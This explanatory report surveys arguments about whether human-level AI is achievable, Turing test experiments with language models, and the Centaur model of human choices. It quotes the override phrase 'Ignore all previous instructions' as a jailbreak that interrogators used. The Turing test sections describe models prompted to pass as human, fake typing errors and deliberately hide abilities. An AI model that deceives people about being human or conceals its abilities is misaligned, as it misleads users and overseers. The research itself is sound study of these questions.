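Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no details, a method whose steps grow as the cube of that number needs a million steps. Trying every combination takes about 10^30 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. Ten more details would multiply that time by about a thousand.

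A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems quickly, although nobody has proved it.

Training even a tiny neural network can be NP-hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that for a network of three simple units, deciding whether any choice of weights would classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. So the universal approximation theorems may guarantee that a good network exists without providing a practical way to find it.

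But Blum and Rivest's theorem is about the worst case. It implies that no fast method is likely to work for every set of examples, though many of the sets that engineers use may still be easy.

### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious argument that reaching human level would take too much computation. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they claim to prove that learning human-like or human-level behaviour from data is intractable.

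They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors and no bias. Ingenia may use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and has a guarantee that a good enough program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task of finding it AI-by-Learning. It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
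|---|---|---|
| Situation (s) | A string of 0s and 1s, at most n digits long, that describes the circumstances | A colleague mentions that her dog died last night |
| Behaviour (b) | A string that describes a possible response | "I'm so sorry" |
| Human-like behaviours | The responses that people might give in that situation | Condolences, a hug, an awkward silence |
| Distribution (D) | The source of the examples, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up | Everything people do, in every situation |
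| Size limit (K) | The length of the longest program allowed | The memory that Ingenia can afford |

The standard for approximating human behaviour is very low. Ingenia's program only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might display 10 of them in a given situation. A program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a "non-negligible" margin, which may shrink as the situation's complexity, n, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and the power is 2, the margin is one in 10,000, so a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

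Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the standard this low. They argue that if meeting even this standard is intractable, building a properly human-like machine from messy real data must be harder.

The intractability proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Given examples that each pair an input string with a 0 or 1, the task is to determine whether a short, efficient program can predict the digit perfectly from the input, or whether no program of that length can do appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is intractable, on the usual assumption about NP-hard problems, even though the two possibilities are so far apart.

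The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its examples to this method, treating the input strings as situations and the digits as human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, since otherwise no program could do so. If it does no better, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist, because the method would very probably have found something better than chance.
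5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until somebody tests it rigorously. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately, because a fast way to model the parts and join them would also be a fast way to model the whole.

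### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) shows that step 2 is flawed. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but step 2 requires it to learn from the examples in any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may be nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

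The proof's one restriction on the distribution is that a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy points out that this excludes very little. Human behaviour has far more structure. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, for example, and people writing sentences seldom produce random strings of letters.

He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The mathematics would not change if "human behaviour" in the proof were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also show that no machine could feasibly learn to tell dark images from light ones.

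The proof shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. A method that simulates a newborn's brain, for example, might learn human behaviour very well but be hopeless at predicting arbitrary strings of digits, and the theorem would still hold.

A defender could reply that human behaviour is close to arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues say that people with pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything computable. If people can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour will come from algorithms that scramble the relation between input and output, as ciphers do, and no fast method could learn to predict that behaviour from examples.

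Guerzhoy considers this reply and doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. The algorithms they do carry out may mostly be known ones, or close to them, and these would be much easier to learn if the training data included code for them. People also usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation, which may make it easier to learn. Some human outputs would remain unpredictable, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key. But other people cannot predict those messages either, so a machine that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

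Another possible defence is that the theorem was always meant to be conditional. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij describes learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification does not answer Guerzhoy's objection, because it concerns the programs that Ingenia may consider and not the behaviour they have to learn.

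### What is left of the proof

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim that achieving human-level AI through learning is provably intractable. It also removes the theoretical reason to expect every current system to be a decoy. Some may well be decoys, but finding out requires comparing them with people.

The theorem about arbitrary distributions still holds, although Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known since 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable from examples. The warning against treating AGI as inevitable also holds, and it doesn't depend on the theorem, because the existence of a program doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

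Repairing the proof would be hard. Its defenders would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of the features that make it hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. Convolutional networks, for example, have a structure that suits photographs. Guerzhoy concedes that researchers may never find equally good biases for human behaviour, but nobody has proved that they don't exist.

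Calling any single target intractable raises another difficulty. If a human-like program exists, so does a very fast method that ignores the examples and prints that program. The method counts as fast even though nobody knows which program to print. Complexity theorists avoid this by studying whole families of problems, so anyone who claims that human behaviour is intractable has to specify the family it belongs to and show that the family contains no easier behaviour in its place.

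*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any coherent claim of AGI must specify the distribution of tasks, meaning how much weight each task gets, or limit which distributions count. A simple theorem in the paper shows that when anyone may choose the weights, a system's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. Suppose a system scores 95% on nine tasks and 20% on a tenth. With equal weights its average is 87.5%, but someone who cares only about the tenth task will give it 20%. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether a machine has reached AGI. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does well at everything.

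### Whether language models can reach it

Someone who rejects all these impossibility arguments may still think that language models cannot reach human level. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They use "form" for things like marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between those marks and what a speaker wants to communicate.

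In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they are about. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

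Guerzhoy answers that the history of physics is evidence about whether a learner with suitable inductive biases could come to predict physical processes. For instance, astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out roughly where Neptune was before anyone had identified it through a telescope. An octopus with a good sense of which explanations are simple might likewise infer a lot about the islands from the messages.

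Evidence from 2026 also counts against the strongest reading of the argument. Gilestro cites seemingly new solutions to five of Erdős's open problems, produced by a system built on a language model. Skill at small talk alone seems unlikely to explain them. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because text can contain the definitions and proofs themselves, whereas it can only describe physical things such as bears. Many current models also learn from pictures and from the results of using tools. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training included more than form, so their argument applies less directly to these models.

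LeCun objects more to the design of current AI systems than to their training data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that intelligent machines need a world model, which predicts how the world will change and how their own actions would affect it. A person, for example, knows that a glass near the edge of a table will fall if someone knocks it. LeCun's proposed machine would imagine several actions, predict their results in fairly abstract terms and choose the best one. He thinks such knowledge explains why a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, and that text alone carries too little of it.

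LeCun has also argued in talks that a language model's errors accumulate because it produces text one piece at a time. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 pieces has about a 37% chance of staying on course. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes current AI agents as able to carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and make decisions along the way. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again, so a mistake need not ruin the rest of the work.

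The case for world models is harder to dismiss than the calculation. The network trained on Othello moves shows that a system can learn to represent the state of a small world by predicting sequences, but an Othello board is much simpler than a kitchen. Success at writing software is also inconclusive, because an agent working on a computer can get most of the information it needs as text. A better test would be whether robots can work in unfamiliar kitchens. If engineers achieve this by adding a separate world model to a language model, both sides could reasonably claim to have been right.

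Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, is more optimistic than LeCun, but he too thinks current systems lack essential abilities. According to Tom's Guide, he listed several in an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator:

- **Continual learning.** People learn from new experiences and use what they have learned later. A model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it encounters something new.
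- **Memory.** Models can now take in much longer texts at once, but may still lose track of important details over a long conversation or task.
- **Reasoning.** Models can solve difficult mathematical problems and still make basic logical mistakes.
- **Consistency.** They perform well on some occasions and badly on others.

Hassabis presents these as problems to solve before AGI arrives, and has since shortened his estimate of when it will. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress in AI agents. The agents' success is evidence that a system can do long and useful work despite these problems, but not that anyone has solved them.

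Continual learning may be the hardest gap to judge from outside, because the software around a model can partly make up for it. If a user tells a model on Monday that a client has changed her name, that software can store a note and show it to the model on Tuesday. The model will then use the right name, although its weights have not changed. Notes are enough for facts like this, but they may be a poor substitute for practice. A bookkeeper usually gets better at the job over a year with the same clients, and she could not pass on all of that skill by giving her successor her notebook.

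## Turing test experiments with language models

Five-minute typed chats are a popular format for running the Turing test with human interrogators. They suit language models well because they require little memory or learning from experience.

### Earlier tests

Before language models, machines did badly on the Turing test. The Loebner Prize ran from 1991 to 2019 without a program winning the silver or gold medal, which were for passing versions of the test. In 2014, the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object that the organisers mistook Turing's forecast about five-minute games for a pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

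Researchers first tested language models in a simpler two-party game, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person. About 1.5 million people played an online version, *Human or Not?*, which used two-minute chats. They recognised the bots in about 60% of the games against them. In later five-minute games, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. These results are hard to interpret because an interrogator who trusts everybody will call every machine human. Having the interrogator compare a person and a machine side by side avoids this problem, since they have to reject one of them.

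### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen used the side-by-side version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses before the experiments, which made it harder to redefine success to suit the results.

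Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw two conversations on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that its replies didn't arrive impossibly fast. Then the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 8 messages over 4.2 minutes.

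Jones and Bergen mainly tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. They gave them one of two prompts, which are instructions given to a model before the conversation. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts included recent news and other background that a human witness would know. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

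A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

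GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed human more often than the humans did, but with the basic prompt it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Overall, both main models met the 70% mark in Turing's forecast even without the persona, though about 25 years later than he expected.

Jones and Bergen then ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. In 396 games with 205 online participants, GPT-5 with the persona won 89 of 150 (59%), LLaMa with the persona won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

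The best model's win rate fell from 73% to 59% when the time was tripled, but the model had also changed, so the extra time may not explain the drop. LLaMa allows a better comparison because it was tested with online participants in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What counts as passing

In the undergraduate study, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 74 of its 107 games. If the interrogators had decided by tossing a coin, it would have won 53.5 on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance of such results from the average, would have been √(107 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.2 games. The model won 20.5 games more than the average, or about four standard deviations. (Jones and Bergen's slightly different calculation gives 3.86.) Coin tosses would produce a result this high less than once in 10,000 attempts.

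A machine doesn't have to do nearly so well to pass. By Jones and Bergen's criterion, it passes unless interrogators pick out the person significantly more often than they would by chance. A machine can therefore pass simply because the experiment was too small to detect a difference in the person's favour.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate a co-author, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in a chat. Thirteen (65%) chose the real person, a result that guessing could easily produce. If 65 out of 100 had chosen correctly, the result would have been three standard deviations above chance, and the system would have failed. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore treat their result as only suggestive.

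Jones and Bergen played many more games. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 against undergraduates, which counts as a pass. But a win rate over that many games is uncertain by nine or ten percentage points either way, so LLaMa may be somewhat worse than a student at seeming human.

A machine could also pass because interrogators were careless, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators who paid no attention would have judged ELIZA to be the human half the time, but they did so in only 23% of games. GPT-4o's low win rate suggests that interrogators could also detect fluent machines. Carelessness cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, since random guessing pulls a win rate towards 50%.

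Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think that ELIZA's win rate was still suspiciously high for such a simple program. But some of the people who chose ELIZA as the human were paying attention, and explained that it was sarcastic or that an AI would not be so rude. They were probably comparing it with polite modern assistants.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score means something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that a machine may fit this idea better than the human witness does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This explains the result well, but it means that "indistinguishable" is the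 wrong word for GPT-4.5, because the interrogators did respond to some difference between it and the people, and usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Differences that judges miss

When judges really do no better than chance, the machine's text may contain nothing that gives it away, or the judges may be missing clues, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers that people and GPT models had written to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed more than 3,800 people pairs of these answers, one written by a person and one by a model.

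A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy. People did much worse. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks.

Models have not always been good judges. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of two-party games. It was right 49% of the time, largely because it judged 81% of the witnesses to be human. Students who read the same transcripts were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, not a statistically significant difference. Being able to ask follow-up questions helped the interrogators little or not at all, although Turing's comparison of the test to an oral examination suggests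 that it should help.

Zhao and colleagues studied isolated written answers, so GPT-5's skill as a judge may not carry over to conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides a way to check this, using 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test automated judges.

### What the interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted instead of asking the questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess that Turing expected. They made small talk about jobs and daily life in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

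The most popular questions were not the most useful. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. A model may obey a message such as "Ignore all previous instructions", whereas a person is likely to be puzzled by it. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models' training data includes many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love.

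But few interrogators tried the successful strategies, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the online participants, but they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question. Sharing a campus and its slang with the human witnesses may have helped them. Even so, most of them judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human.

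### Why ignorance and typing errors helped

Interrogators most often justified their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style, such as a typing error. They seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning, but they were usually right when they took ignorance as a sign that the witness was human. One wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

A machine can fail a Turing test by knowing too much. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the prompt for GPT-4 in the earlier two-party test described it as not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math". In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the three-party study, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

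Rathi and colleagues compared prompts more directly. When a prompt told GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, students who read the transcripts judged it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. When the prompt simply asked it to pass as human, the figure was 30%. The first prompt changed the model's tone as well as its spelling, so the difference cannot be attributed to the errors alone. But Zhao and colleagues found that typing errors were a sign of a human author, so faking them could help a model pass as human.

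A machine that surpasses people stops resembling them, which is the third part of the paradox. Turing foresaw this when he wrote that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified. A more capable model may therefore have a lower win rate than a weaker one, unless it also learns which abilities to hide.

Jones and Bergen deny that such tricks fully explain a machine's success, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying just as hard. That is true, but the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% by getting it to behave differently, without changing the underlying model. A convincing mistake is also only superficially human-like if the machine makes it on purpose. For example, a model may write "teh" because it was instructed to misspell words, not because it hit two keys in the wrong order as a person would.

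### Who deserves credit for the persona?

The persona prompt worked so well partly because Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They argue that this does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs instructions, and a model with none would reveal that it was an AI. They add that engineers could train the same behaviour into a model. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, have looked for signs of human-likeness in Jones and Bergen's transcripts in order to do this.

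These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 with the persona passed, but they are less persuasive as evidence of GPT-4.5's intelligence. Part of the game is working out what would convince an interrogator, and with the basic prompt the model had to do this itself. It had the goal, the rules and the recent news, and still lost almost two games in three. In the press release, Bergen similarly distinguishes the ability to appear human-like from the ability to work out what that would take.

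### Longer games and better judges

Temtsin and colleagues think it is premature to claim that a language model has passed the Turing test. In their experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, interrogators could talk to both witnesses for as long as they liked and took about 14 minutes on average. They identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Turing's standard for the machine was the interrogators' error rate in that game, which hardly anyone had measured. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), not significantly different from chance. The 50% standard that Jones and Bergen used therefore seems a reasonable substitute for Turing's.

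The choice of model and prompt is probably a better explanation for GPT-4-Turbo's poor performance than the extra time. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant relation between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. They told GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors, but also to use formal language and seldom ask questions in return, nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy teenager persona. The related GPT-4o also lost about four games in five when it had no persona. One older model's poor performance doesn't show that language models in general fail long games, and GPT-5 did well in 15-minute games.

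Better-motivated judges may be a more serious threat. Rahimov and colleagues complain that Jones and Bergen did not pay a bonus for correct answers or check that participants had understood the instructions, and that people who kept switching roles may have become confused. They tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, under two sets of conditions, each time with a prompt that told it to pose as a person:

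- **Simple test.** Interrogators had a two-minute chat with one witness and earned no bonus. They were right in 18 of 41 games (44%).
- **Enhanced test.** Interrogators spent five minutes with a person and the model side by side. They had to pass a quiz on the instructions first, and both they and the human witness earned a bonus if the interrogator was right. They were right in 22 of 31 games (71%).

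The same model passed one test and failed the other. However, Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the format, the quiz and the pay together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Jones and Bergen's games already used the side-by-side format and lasted five minutes. Only the quiz, the bonus and the fixed roles would be new to them, and nobody has tried these on a model as strong as GPT-4.5.

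Expert judges are another possibility, but Jones and Bergen leave this to future research. They found that interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. That is weak evidence about experts, because familiarity with chatbots is different from practice at catching them. Under a proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers would first identify the experts by running games to find out which people are best at spotting machines, and then test new machines on those people only.

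Such tests may well produce different verdicts on the same model. Jones and Bergen titled their 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In the title of the journal version, they claimed only that the models pass "a standard three-party Turing test", which is more defensible.

### A Turing test for any two agents

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) extends the imitation game so that any agent can try to imitate any other.

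1. One copy of B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner.
2. Half the time, the partner is another copy of B. The rest of the time, it is A, with instructions to imitate B.
3. The judge decides whether the partner is B.
4. A passes if the judge is right no more than ½ + ε of the time, where ε is a small margin that the researchers choose.

If A passes as B, they write A ≥ B. A may be able to imitate B even if B cannot imitate A, so the relation would distinguish machines that match people from machines that surpass them. A machine would rank above people if it could pass for a person but no person could pass for it.

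Mitropolsky and colleagues have so far tried the game only on language models. They ran 2,160 games between nine models and scored each by averaging its success as imitator and as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.75 and GPT-5.4 with 0.73, while the small model Ministral 8B came last with 0.45. Models that imitated well did not always judge well. For example, GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91% of the time but judged correctly only 55% of the time.

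The ranking broadly matches those from well-known benchmarks, even though the game has no fixed questions. This suggests that imitation draws on general ability, at least when the judges are capable. But the ranking covers only nine models, and some were so much weaker than others that almost any sensible test would have put them near the bottom.

The models were also tougher interrogators than people. They asked about maths, science, logic, coding or facts in 63% of the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, although they asked even more often about style and identity. Good judges did better with more exchanges. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised Gemini's impersonation of it in 40% of games after one exchange and in 90% after three or more, while Ministral 8B gained almost nothing from extra exchanges. If the same is true of people, longer Turing tests will be harder for machines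 only when the interrogators know what to ask.

A very capable imitator can still fail the generalized test. For example, if every copy of B knows a secret password and asks its partner for it, A will fail however intelligent it is, because it has never interacted with a copy of B. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore propose a version in which A can question a copy of B before the game starts. In their trials, this helped Gemini imitate Claude almost perfectly, but it made some other imitations worse, possibly because the imitator exaggerated what it had just seen.

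French's question about "Flugblogs" is a milder version of the password, and training a language model on human text is somewhat like the preliminary interview.

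## Comparing models with people in psychology experiments

The interrogator in a Turing test can judge a witness by anything, including its spelling. Psychologists can compare models with people more systematically by running the same experiment on both and recording what they do.

One common experiment is the two-armed bandit. A participant chooses again and again between two slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. A model that wins as much as the average person has reached human level at this game. To find out whether it plays in a human-like way, researchers have to look at more than its winnings:

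- **Choices.** People try both machines before settling on one. Does the model explore for about as long?
- **Errors.** When the better machine stops paying out, people keep playing it for a few more rounds. Does the model make the same mistake?
- **Response times.** People tend to take longer when the options seem equally good. Does anything in the model correspond to that delay?
- **Variation.** Some people are cautious and others reckless. Do repeated runs of the model differ as much as people do?

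### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to imitate people in experiments is a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) claim that the model can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

The researchers first compiled Psych-101, a data set of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other topics. They rewrote each experiment by hand as text. In a gardening task, for instance, the text describes a tree's leaves and branches, then gives the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it and the points earned.

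They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, which means they trained the finished model further on this narrower material. They added new weights equal to 0.15% of Llama's original number and adjusted only those, and only to improve predictions of what participants chose. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues set aside 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur received a record of everything one of these participants had seen and done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. If it assigned probability p to the choice the person made, it scored −ln p. The average of these scores is called the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. A model that assigned 100% to every choice people made would score 0, and one that assigned 50% to each of two options would score 0.69.

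Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models, which are equations that psychologists write to describe a particular mental process. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the actual choice a 64% probability every time would score 0.44, and one that gave it 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

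Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, because some people learn faster or choose more randomly than others. Binz and colleagues fitted each model with one set of parameters for everybody, but Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices in the text.

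### New experiments

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. This table gives the negative log-likelihoods for three of them.

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | A story about magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A third option in a task that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
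| Logical reasoning | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first test was fairly easy, since only the story had changed. In the second, the cognitive model was a weak comparison, because its parameter values came from a two-option game. It did little better than giving each of the three options an equal chance, which would score 1.10, so Centaur's improvement over Llama is more informative. The logic test was the least like Centaur's training, and the typical probability given to people's answers rose only from about 15% with Llama to 19% with Centaur.

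Unlike people, Centaur does not take longer over hard choices, so Binz and colleagues tested response times indirectly. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities across the options before each choice and used this to predict nearly four million human response times. This accounted for 87% of the variation in those times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. These percentages can include variation explained by some people being slower than others overall, so the gaps between them matter more than the 87%.

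### Playing without a person to follow

A model can predict people's next choices well and still behave quite unlike them when it plays alone. Suppose a woman plays slot machine A for 55 rounds and then machine B for 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice correctly predicts 98 of her 99 later choices, missing only the switch. If the same program plays by itself, it will stay with its first machine forever, even after that machine stops paying out.

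Namazova and colleagues used a program much like this to explain why they let Centaur play alone, relying only on its own past choices. In one game, the first machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time after that. Centaur had predicted the choices in this game better than Llama, but when it played, it switched machines less reliably than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning equation, not from people, which makes the prediction score less interesting. But people and animals do switch after several rounds.

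They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule, such as matching by colour or shape, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using the old rule after a change, or stopped using the correct one, substantially more often than people did.

The two teams disagree on a third task. In the horizon task, participants get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play this task alone, and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices ahead. Both results may be correct, because Namazova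 and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine, whereas Binz and colleagues measured its rewards and summarised its exploration in a single number. If so, Centaur earned about as much as people without showing the behaviour that the task was designed to detect.

### Models in place of participants

A model that behaved like people when run on its own could replace them in pilot studies. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to predict which design would produce the largest effect, or how many participants a study needs. Such a simulator would not have to explain human behaviour, and Namazova and colleagues compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But its responses would have to vary as people's do, because a study's results depend on how much its participants differ.

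Early language models were very poor at reproducing the variety in people's answers. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies, about a thousand times each. In six of the studies, it gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs to a question that the analysis depended on. It described itself as strongly conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and as moderate in the other four. It chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because GPT-3.5 answered questions of taste and opinion as if they had one right answer.

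In the other eight studies, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings. A large project that repeated the same studies with people reproduced only four.

The size of the effects was a bigger problem. People tend to think a gift is more generous if it is expensive for its kind. For example, they rate an expensive scarf as more generous than a cheap coat that costs slightly more. Psychologists measure such an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation within a group. The result was 0.78 for people. For GPT-3.5, it was 9.25, probably in part because its answers varied so little. A researcher who used GPT-3.5's figure to plan a study would conclude that two or three people per group were enough, but based on the human figure, the study would need more than 25.

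GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and training on individual people's choices seems to help. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was last rewarded, and others mix the two. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's runs covered the same range. Its runs also differed from one another in Namazova and colleagues' slot machine game, but not in the way people do. Some never changed machine, while others switched almost at random.

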